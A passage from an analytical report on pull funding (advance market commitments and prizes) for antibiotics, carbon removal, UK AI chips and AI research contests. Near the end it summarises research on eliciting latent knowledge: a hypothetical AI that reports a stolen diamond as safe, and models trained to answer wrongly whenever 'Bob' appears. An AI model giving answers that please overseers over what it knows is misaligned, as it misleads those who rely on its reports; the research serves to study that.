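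Some lawmakers had other worries, according to Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which helped to rewrite the bill. They were not sure that it would produce "really good drugs", and thought it might give the health department too much freedom to choose winners. The points system was meant to address these worries by requiring a drug to reach the minimum score to get anything and giving larger contracts for higher scores.

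How well this works depends on numbers the bill leaves the department to set, including the minimum score and the weight of each criterion. The criteria include a new way of attacking bacteria and better results for patients, but also easier storage and manufacturing in the United States. If the minimum is low, a company could collect $75 million a year for a drug with only several minor advantages. The department would have to hold a public hearing, where critics could object, before publishing its scoring rules. Requiring a minimum score for benefit to patients, as well as a minimum total, would still be safer.

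A drug that works only about as well as an existing one can still be worth paying for, because it is useful when a factory fails or when bacteria become resistant to only one of the two. The House bill allows for this by giving the second and third drugs for an infection some points, but fewer than the first. After Merck's decision about Recarbrio, the physician Amesh Adalja called the resulting gap "immediate but narrow", because doctors had good alternatives for most of the infections the drug treated but few for one difficult kind.

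A small subscription might have been enough to keep Recarbrio on sale, and keeping existing drugs on sale is probably the best use of the lower English bands too. Once a company has developed a drug, the fee only has to cover the cost of continuing to supply it. £5 million a year could do that, though it would never pay for a new trial. But governments should then describe these payments as the price of keeping a backup, not as spending on innovation.

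### A prize for a test

In 2014 Britain tried a different approach to the same problem, with a prize named after the longitude reward of 1714. The organisers wanted a cheap, accurate and fast test that would help health workers decide on the spot whether a patient needed an antibiotic, and which one. Doctors who must wait days for a laboratory result often prescribe an antibiotic just in case.

In June 2024 the £8 million prize went to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, for a test for urinary tract infections. From a urine sample, it shows within 15 minutes whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and within 45 minutes which antibiotics would work. The test met a real need, though only for one group of infections. The prize took ten years to win, which counts against Diamandis's view that people lose interest in a prize after about eight years.

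The test has been slow to reach patients. The UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025), a progress report from September, described studies of the test in care homes and family doctors' surgeries rather than routine use. Three months earlier, the Public Accounts Committee had found that the health service still used diagnostic tests too little in general. Some delay is reasonable, because a test can meet a prize's technical standard without changing what doctors prescribe, and the studies should show whether this one changes prescribing.

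Cost is likely to be another obstacle. According to the UK government, family doctors in England cut antibiotic prescriptions by 1.1 million in a year and saved £6.3 million on drugs, or about £5.70 a prescription. A surgery that pays more than that for a test will usually lose money even when the test shows that the patient needs no antibiotic. The main benefit is slower resistance, which helps patients at other surgeries.

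The prize paid for a working test but gave nobody a reason to buy it. Unlike an antibiotic, a good test is worth more the more widely doctors use it, so a payment per unit would help. The government could have offered a smaller prize along with an AMC that subsidised the first few million tests. A single lump sum for an antibiotic would have paid the company regardless of sales, but the company could have collected the money and then, like Merck, stopped selling the drug.

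## Carbon removal: buying tons before the industry exists

Removing a ton of carbon dioxide from the air slows warming very slightly for everybody, whether or not they paid for it. There is no single person who benefits, as there is with a test for urinary infections, so a company that learned to remove carbon dioxide cheaply would still have no customers.

Most buyers so far are companies with voluntary climate targets. They buy credits, each representing one metric ton of carbon dioxide, and credits for permanent removal are among the most expensive. *Voluntary demand for CDR* (carbon dioxide removal; Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) gives average 2025 prices of $17 a ton for planting and managing forests and $593 for direct air capture, which filters the gas out of the air for storage underground. A forest can burn down and release its carbon, but a company that only wants to claim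 a ton has little reason to pay 35 times as much for more secure storage.

The carbon removal industry is far smaller than climate targets would require. Frontier (2025), a group of companies that buy carbon removal together, estimates that the world will need to remove 5 to 10 billion tons a year by 2050. In 2024, suppliers worldwide delivered about 35,000 tons that should stay stored for more than 1,000 years.

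### How Frontier buys

The payments company Stripe started Frontier in April 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and the consultancy McKinsey. They planned to spend about $1 billion by 2030 through what they called an AMC, modeled on the pneumococcal commitment. Frontier's staff assess suppliers and arrange the deals, and the member companies pay.

Frontier's *Apply* describes two kinds of purchase. Young companies can get a prepurchase of roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million, which the buyers pay before any carbon is removed and may never get back. Companies that have tested their method in a small pilot can get an offtake agreement, usually for $10 million to $50 million, under which the buyers pay an agreed price for each ton only after delivery. Most of the money goes to offtakes, and about three quarters of the companies that had one by January 2025 had started with a prepurchase.

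The table shows six of the offtakes, using the sums and tons in Frontier's *Writing*, its list of announcements.

| Supplier and method | Signed | Total price | Tons | Price per ton | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirloom: direct air capture | November 2023 | $26.6 million | 26,900 | $989 | By 2030 |
| Lithos: crushed rock on farmland | December 2023 | $57.1 million | 154,240 | $370 | By 2028 |
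| Vaulted Deep: waste injected underground | May 2024 | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 | 2024–2027 |
| Hafslund Celsio: capture at a waste incinerator | April 2025 | $31.6 million | 100,000 | $316 | 2029–2030 |
| NULIFE: waste turned into oil and buried | December 2025 | $44.2 million | 122,000 | $362 | 2026–2030 |
| 44.01: carbon dioxide turned into rock underground | October 2026 | $11.7 million | 20,932 | $559 | 2028–2031 |

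Frontier negotiates a separate price with each supplier. A single price, as in the pneumococcal contracts, would have worked badly. At $400 a ton, Heirloom would probably not have taken part, and the suppliers with the lowest costs could have used up the fund. Frontier is looking for methods that could remove carbon cheaply and on a very large scale in a few decades, and today's price is a poor guide to which methods those are.

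### How open the offer is

Any company can apply, and Frontier had examined more than 500 by the start of 2026. Its published criteria require a method that stores carbon for more than 1,000 years and doesn't compete for farmland. The method must also have a path to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year. Frontier may still turn down a company that meets all the criteria, because it also considers whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would add variety to its portfolio, and whether the money would speed the company up.

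Frontier is a pool of pledged money that pays for a series of advance purchase agreements with chosen suppliers, so it is not an AMC in the strict sense. A vaccine company could read the pneumococcal specification and work out whether its product was likely to qualify, but a carbon removal company has to guess how Frontier's reviewers will judge its prospects. That makes the reward harder to count on before the company has done the work.

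Frontier has a good reason to choose, though. Nobody can test today whether a method will cost less than $100 a ton in 2045, so somebody has to judge a forecast to apply that criterion. Clancy and colleagues recommend prizes and AMCs for problems where the funder can specify a solution, which Frontier can only partly do.

However, a mistaken judgement by Frontier can exclude a whole method. Frontier doesn't buy biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste that farmers mix into soil. Yet biochar accounted for more than 60% of the credits that registries issued in 2025 for newer removal methods, according to Johnstone and colleagues. Leaving it out is defensible because biochar costs only about $136 a ton and already has other buyers, so Frontier's money would make less difference. But a company whose method Frontier rejects needs another large buyer that judges the method differently.

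Frontier's offer may have helped bring in new suppliers. Frontier counts about a dozen companies in the field in 2022 and hundreds now, but not all of that growth can be credited to the offer. Frontier itself dates the start of the rush to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, and Microsoft has bought far more carbon removal than Frontier has. A survey of Frontier's suppliers gives more direct evidence. Two thirds of the founders in a group of nine companies that received prepurchases in 2024 said Frontier's launch had played a part in their decision to start a company. The group is small and had just received money from Frontier, so the figure probably overstates Frontier's influence. Still, it suggests that the pledge influenced founders before they had any contract. The pneumococcal commitment apparently had no such effect on vaccine research.

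### One supplier's progress

Vaulted Deep, based in Houston, turns sewage sludge, manure and food waste into a slurry and pumps it into deep wells. Much of the carbon would otherwise return to the air as the waste rotted or burned. The company began in 2023 as an offshoot of a waste disposal business that had used the same wells and pumps for years, so it had much less research to do than most of its competitors.

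Frontier's members were Vaulted's first customers. In September 2023 they prepaid for 1,666 tons of carbon removal, and Vaulted had delivered all of it by May 2024. That month the members signed a $58.3 million offtake agreement for 152,480 tons. The deal paid for three new wells and gave buyers the option of more tons from later projects at lower prices, according to Frontier (2024). Canary Media compared the 152,480 tons to about 40% of the yearly emissions of one American gas-fired power station.

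Vaulted Deep (2024) reports that it had delivered the first tons under the offtake by October 2024. It had planned to deliver 18,321 tons to Frontier's members that year. It delivered 12,000 tons across all its customers, so the members received at most two thirds of what they expected. By Frontier's count, those 12,000 tons were still more than any other carbon removal company delivered in 2024.

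Vaulted has probably fallen behind, though Frontier doesn't publish a running total for each supplier. If Vaulted had met its 2024 target and spread the rest evenly over the next three years, it would have delivered about 97,000 tons by the start of October 2026, but all of Frontier's suppliers together had delivered fewer than 92,000. Vaulted may always have planned to deliver most of its tons in 2027, but it would need a very productive year to finish on time.

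NULIFE, a Canadian company that also buries waste, got its offtake at an earlier stage. When Frontier's members signed the $44.2 million deal, NULIFE had delivered more than half but not all of its 2024 prepurchase (Frontier, 2025). Frontier therefore uses prepurchases to evaluate companies, but doesn't require a company to complete one before it gets an offtake.

### What counts as a ton

Tons of removed carbon dioxide have to be calculated because they can't be counted like vaccine doses. For Vaulted, the main steps are to weigh the carbon that goes down the well and subtract the emissions from trucks, pumps and equipment. Suppose 100 tons of sludge contain 10 tons of carbon, enough to form 36.7 tons of carbon dioxide at 3.67 tons per ton of carbon. If the work emitted 6 tons, Vaulted could claim 30.7. But if a fifth of the carbon would have stayed in the ground at a landfill anyway, the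 real gain is only 23.4 tons. At $382 a ton, that assumption about the landfill changes the value of the removal by about $2,800.

Carbon removal by crushed rock is much harder to measure. As the rock weathers, it reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater, and the carbon eventually washes into rivers and the sea. The supplier has to sample fields and estimate how much rock has reacted. Lithos spread 300,000 tons of rock in 2024, which Frontier expected to remove 75,000 tons of carbon dioxide as it weathers. The supplier does most of the work long before anyone can measure the removal. Johnstone and colleagues report that measurements of such methods remain very uncertain and that independent scientific assessments of how the newer methods perform are scarce.

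Frontier leaves counting the tons to outside registries, which issue a credit once an independent auditor has checked the work. Offtake suppliers must use a registry and a measurement method that Frontier has approved, and by March 2026 it had approved four of the seven registries reviewed. Frontier's *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes* (2026) requires safeguards against registries earning more by issuing more credits. Frontier also reduces the number of tons it credits when the measurements are doubtful. Prepurchases don't need a registry, but outside scientists advise the buyers on whether to accept each delivery.

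Frontier signed its contract with Lithos in December 2023, but Frontier did not approve a method for measuring weathered rock until January 2025. Lithos had a price per ton before it knew exactly what Frontier would accept as a ton, much as Harrison did not know exactly what the Board of Longitude would accept. Lithos has somewhat better protection, because an outside registry decides how many credits to issue. Frontier could hardly have waited for measurement rules, because nobody had written them for most of these methods in 2022, and registries needed real projects before they could write them.

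### Five percent delivered

By October 2026, Frontier's members had contracted to spend $679 million on 1,835,427 tons, about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. At the average price, those tons cost about $34 million, so the members have paid only a small part of what they promised.

Much of the gap exists because many deliveries aren't due yet. Hafslund Celsio doesn't have to deliver anything until 2029, and 44.01 doesn't have to until 2028. Deliveries are also growing quickly, and about 64,000 of the tons arrived after November 2025. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) reports that suppliers across the whole market for long-lasting removal have delivered about 3% of the tons they have sold. The figure is 13% without Microsoft's and Frontier's purchases, which are mostly long contracts.

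Some suppliers are late, however. Frontier (2026) told its members in January that many suppliers had missed their dates or delivered less than promised. Registries took longer than expected to verify tons, equipment performed worse as companies scaled it up, and storage sites were slow to open. Supercritical (2026), which sells carbon credits, found that suppliers of biochar, a simpler method, delivered 54% less than forecast in 2025. Direct air capture has done worst. Buyers contracted for more than a million tons of it in 2024 and 2025, but registries issued about 1,800 credits. The first North American company to deliver any, Canada's Deep Sky, did so only in June 2026 (Stephenson, 2026).

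The contracts that end soonest will be a better test than the overall percentage. Vaulted, Lithos and the direct air capture company CarbonCapture have together promised about 352,000 tons by 2028, almost four times what all of Frontier's suppliers have delivered so far. Delivering a year late would be normal for a first plant, but it would be a failure if suppliers gave up or could deliver only by losing money on every ton. If a supplier gave up, buyers under an offtake would keep their money but would have lost several years. Frontier expects some companies, and even whole methods, to fail. That is reasonable, since American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) counts more than 500 start-ups in the field.

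Prices matter as much as deliveries, because the purpose of buying early is to make removal cheaper. Frontier's contracts show little sign of that so far. Its members agreed to pay an average of about $415 a ton in contracts signed between November 2025 and October 2026, compared with $363 before. The newer contracts cover different methods, so this doesn't show that any one method became more expensive. But if suppliers' second and third contracts are no cheaper per ton than their first, Frontier will have achieved little beyond buying some tons of removal.

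### A prize for the same industry

Elon Musk's foundation gave $100 million for XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which opened in 2021. To win, a team had to remove at least 1,000 tons in a year and store the carbon for at least a century. It also had to estimate its costs at a scale of a million tons a year and explain how it could reach a billion. XPRIZE gave some teams money to build with by awarding $20 million early on, with $1 million going to each of 15 promising teams and a total of $5 million to students.

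In April 2025 XPRIZE awarded its $50 million grand prize to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India. NetZero, a biochar company, won $15 million, Vaulted won $8 million, and UNDO, another crushed-rock company, won $5 million. XPRIZE also gave $1 million each to Planetary, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater, and to a direct air capture project involving 44.01.

Frontier and XPRIZE often picked the same companies. Frontier's members prepaid Mati, Planetary and Vaulted in 2023 and signed an offtake with 44.01 in 2026. NetZero's XPRIZE award shows how much the rules matter, because its biochar could meet the prize's 100-year standard but biochar isn't on Frontier's list.

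The prize rewarded a year of work and did not buy any future tons. Vaulted removed 9,986 tons for the contest, according to YesPress' *Vaulted Deep*, about ten times the minimum, and can spend its $8 million however it likes. At Frontier's average price, the same sum would buy about 21,600 tons, and Vaulted would be paid only after removing them. A prize suits a company that needs cash to expand, but it won't persuade a bank that somebody will buy the next plant's output. The judges also couldn't directly reward low costs at a million tons a year, only a convincing estimate of them.

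### When the biggest buyer stops

Frontier is the second-largest buyer of permanent carbon removal, after Microsoft. By April 2026 Microsoft had contracted for more than 36 million tons, about 20 times as much as Frontier's members and 78.5% of all tons in disclosed sales, by Rink's count. Vaulted also depends on Microsoft, which agreed in July 2025 to buy up to 4.9 million tons from the company over 12 years (May 2025, *Vaulted Deep selects Isometric for Microsoft offtake agreement*). That maximum is 32 times the size of Frontier's contract with Vaulted.

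Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but no law requires it to. In early April 2026 its staff told at least three developers that it was shelving contracts still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, replied that the programme had not ended and that Microsoft might "adjust the pace or volume" of its buying. S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026), which carried the reply, noted that the company's emissions had risen as it built data centres, which should have increased its need for removal. But by June Microsoft was saying that its earlier purchases might be enough to meet its targets, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026).

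Microsoft has not stopped completely. In June it agreed to buy about 37,000 tons from Alt Carbon, an Indian crushed-rock company that had received a Frontier prepurchase (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). That is about 0.1% of what it had already contracted. In August Aker Solutions (2026), a Norwegian engineering company, announced an agreement with Microsoft to help carbon capture and removal projects get ready for investment, but did not mention any purchase. Across the market, buyers contracted for 1.39 million tons in July, less than half the monthly average for the previous 12 months, according to cCarbon. That count includes forests and covers a single month, so it is only weak evidence of the pause's effect.

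People in the industry have argued that it can survive the pause. Giana Amador of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, told Axios in *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* that supply is a bigger problem than demand, since most projects remove only thousands of tons a year. She is right about companies that already have contracts, which have years of deliveries ahead of them. But a company that was about to sign with Microsoft now has no customer for its first large plant.

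Other buyers seem unlikely to fill the gap. Johnstone and colleagues saw only a small recent increase in purchases by these buyers and concluded that demand is probably too weak to expand the industry much. Rink found that purchases by everyone except Microsoft and Frontier grew by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025, though from almost nothing. At that rate, they would replace Microsoft's buying in about two years. Johnstone and colleagues' view is more convincing because a buyer that wants a few thousand tons cannot finance a plant that removes a hundred thousand a year.

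### Fewer, longer contracts

In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million from buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify and a new member, the AI company Anthropic. It plans to place most of the money with about 10 to 15 companies, in contracts that last 8 to 10 years and could run until 2040. If those companies received all of it, they would get an average of $61 million to $92 million each, more than any supplier in the table.

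Longer contracts make large plants easier to finance. Suppose a plant costs $200 million to build and another $100 a ton to run, and removes 100,000 tons a year. If its investors want a 10% return and can rely on only three years of sales, it has to charge about $904 a ton. With ten years of sales, it can charge $425. Frontier therefore gets a lower price by promising to buy for longer, but that leaves less money for companies it hasn't heard of yet. It will continue to make some prepurchases and research grants, so newcomers can still get funding.

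Frontier's new contracts also come with a condition that the first ones lacked. In *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), Frontier says it will favour projects with a credible account of how government policy will pay for removal when its own contracts end. This is sensible because Frontier's whole $1.8 billion would buy only 18 million tons even at $100 each. But start-ups would have to predict what governments will do in the late 2030s, and even a single bill is hard to predict, as companies that developed antibiotics in the hope of the PASTEUR Act have found.

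Later buyers will need a lot of money as well as a willingness to buy. Frontier now expects direct air capture to cost $200 to $300 a ton at large scale, at least twice the limit in its own criteria. Its estimate for a newer method, grinding up certain rocks and leaving them to absorb carbon dioxide from the air, rose from less than $80 a ton in January 2026 to between $80 and $120 in June. Frontier thinks the whole industry will eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

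Governments could raise such sums by buying removal themselves or by making polluters buy it. A factory in an emissions trading scheme will pay for removal only if it costs less than a permit to pollute, or if regulators require it. The European Union, Britain and Japan are working on including removal in their schemes, and Canada, Denmark and Sweden have begun to buy some. Carbon180, a group that campaigns for such policies, says a 2026 spending law in the United States provided about $116 million for carbon removal, including money for a federal purchasing programme. Rink doubts that policy will replace Microsoft's demand before 2029.

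The need will arise sooner than that. In 2024 and 2025, Frontier's suppliers began building plants that could together remove about 2 million tons a year. At $370 a ton, one year's output would cost $740 million, more than Frontier's members have contracted to spend since 2022. Gavi had decided to offer the pneumococcal vaccine before donors pledged their $1.5 billion, so the vaccine's suppliers had a likely customer for the years after the subsidy, but carbon removal companies are building plants without one.

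## Artificial intelligence: early purchase of chips and prizes for research

Companies that design new AI chips have a large market, unlike carbon removal companies. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, puts the industry's growth at about 30% a year. But a few big companies dominate it. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) points out that a newcomer has to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software before any customer can try its chip in a working data centre. In November 2025 the British government offered to be the first customer.

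### From a promise to three contracts

In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, AI minister Narayan (2025) told a House of Lords committee that the government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once the chipmakers reached a performance benchmark. He called this an advance market commitment. In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million and limited it to inference chips, which run trained AI models.

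The chips will go into a £750 million supercomputer that researchers and small companies can use for free. A second purchase of specialised chips will take £250 million of that budget. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the remaining £350 million will pay for hardware from established companies and for the data centre.

The government planned to choose suppliers that summer but did not announce them until 6 December. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Fractile and OLIX design chips specifically for inference. Lumai, which began at the University of Oxford, makes processors that do some of the calculation with light. The government has not said how the three will share the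 money.

The published performance test is vague. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* states only, in its notes, that the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. A chip can answer one user quickly but serve thousands slowly, or save electricity but cost more to buy. The government's announcements give no figures for speed, energy use or price. Bidders may have seen a fuller specification, but a company deciding in 2025 whether to design a chip for this offer had little public information about the performance required.

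The date used to define "current" chips also matters. The new chips are due to start work in early 2028, about 14 months after the announcement. Suppose established chips improve by 40% a year in performance per pound. A chip that is 1.5 times as good as its best rival in December 2026 would then be only about 1% ahead when it starts work. If the contracts compare it with 2026 chips, the government could end up with hardware no better than it could buy elsewhere, but if they compare it with 2028 chips, suppliers must beat products that their rivals have not yet announced.

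Little is publicly known about the payment terms either. Under the plan in Narayan's letter, the government would buy only after a company had reached the benchmark, which is pull funding. The December announcement says the government is buying early to help the companies bring their products to market. If it pays before the chips arrive and pass a test, the contracts are closer to prepurchases than to pull funding.

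Delivery also depends on the government having a site for the chips. In July it was still looking for an organisation to host the supercomputer, whose first phase will need up to 10 megawatts of power. If the site isn't ready in time, finished chips could sit in storage, as some pneumococcal vaccine did when countries weren't ready for it.

### Who could have won

Under a strict AMC, any company whose chip passed the test could sell to the government. Raconteur noted in June that the plan did not require the government to buy from companies based in Britain. In a general answer on computing that month, a minister said procurement depended on value, security and performance rather than a supplier's nationality (UK Parliament, 2026). But ministers also presented the offer as an opportunity for British firms, and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) concluded that ministers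 had at least tilted the competition towards them. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), from the university centre that runs one of the existing supercomputers, named Fractile and OLIX as likely beneficiaries six months before they won.

By December the government was listing the contracts under the heading "Buying British" in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026). These companies may have had the best chips, so none of this proves that the competition was unfair. But a foreign company with a good design would have had reason to doubt that it could win, and an AMC attracts unknown suppliers only if they believe they can win.

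The contracts leave only about £3 million of the £150 million, so a fourth company with a better chip in 2027 will have to compete for the later £250 million. The pneumococcal commitment also led to contracts with named companies, but UNICEF published the price and the specification first and reserved some money for newcomers. The British offer is better described as a competition for advance purchase agreements.

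Ministers prefer British suppliers partly because they want to depend less on other countries, but the contracts can achieve only some of that. DSIT's plan acknowledges that only a few places make the most advanced chips and that small companies struggle to get access to their factories, so a chip designed in Bristol may still depend on a foreign factory.

### What the state added

Two of the three winners appeared well funded. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026. In November it raised more than £500 million in a round that valued it at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The government's venture fund and development bank took part, alongside private investors including CapitalG and Lightspeed. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year. The government's fund then joined another OLIX round, which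 the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes only as "nine-figure", meaning at least £100 million or $100 million.

If the three companies shared the contracts equally, each would get about £49 million, less than a tenth of what Fractile had raised the month before. Fractile seems very unlikely to have abandoned its chip without that money. Investors might have valued the company less if no government had promised to buy such chips, but they also knew that the worldwide market could reach $1 trillion a year in the early 2030s, to which a pledge of £150 million adds very little.

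The contracts may still have an effect that more investment would not. DSIT argues that a working installation gives later customers evidence that a chip is reliable, and even a company with £500 million in the bank has to find a willing first customer. This argument is strongest for Lumai, whose technology differs most from what data centres already use and which the government did not name among the recipients of its equity investment.

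Being wrong about additionality also matters less here, because the government needs the computing power anyway. When donors added $3.50 to the price of a vaccine dose that a company would have supplied regardless, they lost the $3.50. A government that buys a chip that would have existed regardless can still use it, and loses only what it paid above the cost of equally useful hardware from an established supplier. That premium is the main figure it should publish.

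A more serious problem is that the government part-owns two of the companies whose products it must judge. Rejecting a chip would reduce the value of its shares. An independent test would help, and Britain has started to set one up. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, set up the Scaling Inference Lab to compare complete systems built from new hardware with commercial systems, as ARIA's *Scaling Compute* explains. The government is spending £25 million to expand the laboratory and £9.8 million on a machine at Durham University where companies can demonstrate their chips. This is push funding, but it should also make the pull funding more credible if the laboratory publishes its results for all three suppliers.

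### Prizes scored by hidden tests

Unlike working chips, many results in AI research have no buyers, because anyone can use a published method for free. Sponsors have offered prizes for such results. The easiest prizes to judge are contests in which a computer scores each entry on problems the entrants have never seen.

The ARC Prize uses visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a program has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019. He wanted puzzles that people find easy but that a program cannot solve by remembering similar examples. In June 2024 he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on 100 hidden puzzles, with smaller prizes for the best scores and papers.

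Entrants upload their programs to the contest website Kaggle, which runs them for up to 12 hours on limited hardware with no internet connection. These rules keep the puzzles secret and stop teams from sending them to a large commercial model or using enormous amounts of computing to get a high score. Winners must publish their code.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score in that year's contest was 55.5%, up from 33% before it began. MindsAI, the team that achieved this score, chose not to publish its method and so could not collect a prize. First place went to a team with 53.5%. Khan found that inventors stayed away when the Society of Arts made them choose between an award and a patent. The ARC Prize deliberately imposes a similar choice because its sponsors want to pay for shared knowledge, so people with the most valuable methods may keep them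 secret.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is much larger, with a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets created in November 2023. The firm set aside $5 million for the first publicly shared AI model to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The model must do this in a competition that the prize's organisers have approved. The rest of the money is for smaller contests along the way.

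In each of the first two contests, programs had to solve 50 new problems for the final ranking. The organisers commissioned new ones because AI models learn from text on the internet, which includes most published problems and their solutions. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer could mark it. The table shows the results.

| | First contest, 2024 | Second contest, 2024–2025 |
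|---|---|---|
| Money on offer | $1.05 million | $2.12 million |
| Winner | Numina, a non-profit group | A team from the chip company Nvidia |
| Problems solved | 29 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| First prize | $131,072 | $262,144 |

The problems in the second contest were harder, so the improvement was greater than the difference in winning scores. The organisers reserved about three quarters of the second contest's prize money for a team that solved at least 47 problems, but no team did. A third contest opened in November 2025 with harder problems and more powerful hardware.

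Marking by computer is cheap and leaves little room for dispute, but the score can fail to measure what the sponsor wants. A medal at the real Olympiad requires written proofs, while these programs could earn a point with a lucky guess or a faulty argument. Fifty problems are also too few to distinguish programs of similar ability. A program with a 60% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would usually score between 23 and 37.

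### Overtaken from outside

In December 2024, a few weeks after the first ARC Prize contest closed, OpenAI tested an early version of its o3 model on a similar set of hidden puzzles. It scored 87.5%, above the 85% that the prize required. The model was not eligible because OpenAI had not released it and it used far more computing than the contest allowed, so the sponsors kept the $600,000 prize.

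Chollet and Knoop released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025 and offered $700,000 for a score of 85%, much as DARPA had announced another contest for driverless vehicles after the first one failed. The best of 1,455 teams reached 24%. Outside the contest, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on a comparable hidden set in February 2026, again at a much higher cost per puzzle than the rules permit. The organisers added a third version the following month, consisting of small video games without instructions, and offered about $2 million for 2026.

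AI models also reached the standard for the $5 million mathematics prize without winning it. In July 2025 unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That November the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached the same standard on the 2025 problems. Anyone could download it, but it did not qualify for the prize because DeepSeek had not entered it in an approved competition.

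A target score therefore goes out of date within a year or two when much richer organisations are working on the same problem for their own reasons. The big laboratories spend billions of dollars on AI, so a $5 million prize is unlikely to affect their plans. After a commercial model passes the target, the prize pays only for doing the same thing cheaply and in public. The ARC Prize's 2025 rules gave each entry about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents a puzzle, a limit that the outside models had not met.

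That is a reasonable thing to buy, and the contests have produced some of it. Numina published a collection of about 860,000 problems with solutions. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) described Nvidia's entry in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* and released 540,000 problems with 3.2 million worked solutions. Other researchers can train models on both collections.

But outside progress also helped the entrants. Numina started from DeepSeek's published model for mathematics, and Nvidia's team trained an Alibaba model on solutions written by newer reasoning models, including one that DeepSeek released midway through the contest. A sponsor can't tell from the rise in scores how much its prize contributed. It would learn more by running the best freely available model on the same hidden problems, under the same limits, at the start and end of each contest, and crediting the entrants only with what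 they added.

### A contest judged by argument

For some goals in AI research, nobody can write a hidden test. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond and has learned to predict what its camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations may register the theft, but when its owners ask whether the diamond is safe, the system may still answer yes.

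This could happen because people train the part of the system that answers questions by rewarding answers that match their own beliefs. The system can earn the reward by reporting the information it has or by predicting what a person looking at the screen would think. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training does not favor one over the other. They differ only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most.

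In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that would favour the honest reporter. The center has no connection with the ARC Prize. Entrants sent written proposals, and the judges tried to think of cases where the method would still produce the imitator. A proposal did well if it survived the obvious counterexamples or contained an idea the judges found new.

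By mid-February the organisers had received 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, or $274,000 in all. No proposal earned the full $50,000. When they announced the results, the organisers said that the number and quality of the entries had surprised them and that several contained tricks or counterexamples they had not seen before. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than they had expected.

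The nearly 200 entries mostly repeated ideas the experts already had, although the case for an open contest is that outsiders may think of something the experts have missed. The overlap suggests either that the obvious ideas were nearly exhausted or that a few weeks was too short to find others. The long report explaining the problem may also have led entrants to think about it as the experts did.

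No winning proposal solved the problem, and the Alignment Research Center moved to a more mathematical approach, trying to formalise what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour. Other researchers studied the question experimentally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched inside language models for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth should. Their method answered yes-or-no questions slightly more accurately than asking the models directly. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that many signals other than truth have this property. In some of their tests, the method detected the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

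Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built a test with known answers. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise, then tried to read the right answer from a model's internal state while it was giving the wrong one. Their best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to develop it. Nobody has shown that such methods would work on a model with knowledge that no person can check, but a future contest could at least score entries on models like these.

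### A contest to find failures

A group led by researchers at New York University opened the Inverse Scaling Prize in June 2022. Larger AI models usually do better at a task than smaller ones. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models do worse, because these might reveal problems that would become more serious as companies built bigger models. They used both a test and judges to assess entries, and offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000.

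Entrants submitted sets of questions, which they could test on publicly available models. The organisers also ran the questions on models that entrants could not use, so a set had to show the pattern beyond the public models. Reviewers then considered how strong and how new the effect was, and whether it mattered outside the laboratory.

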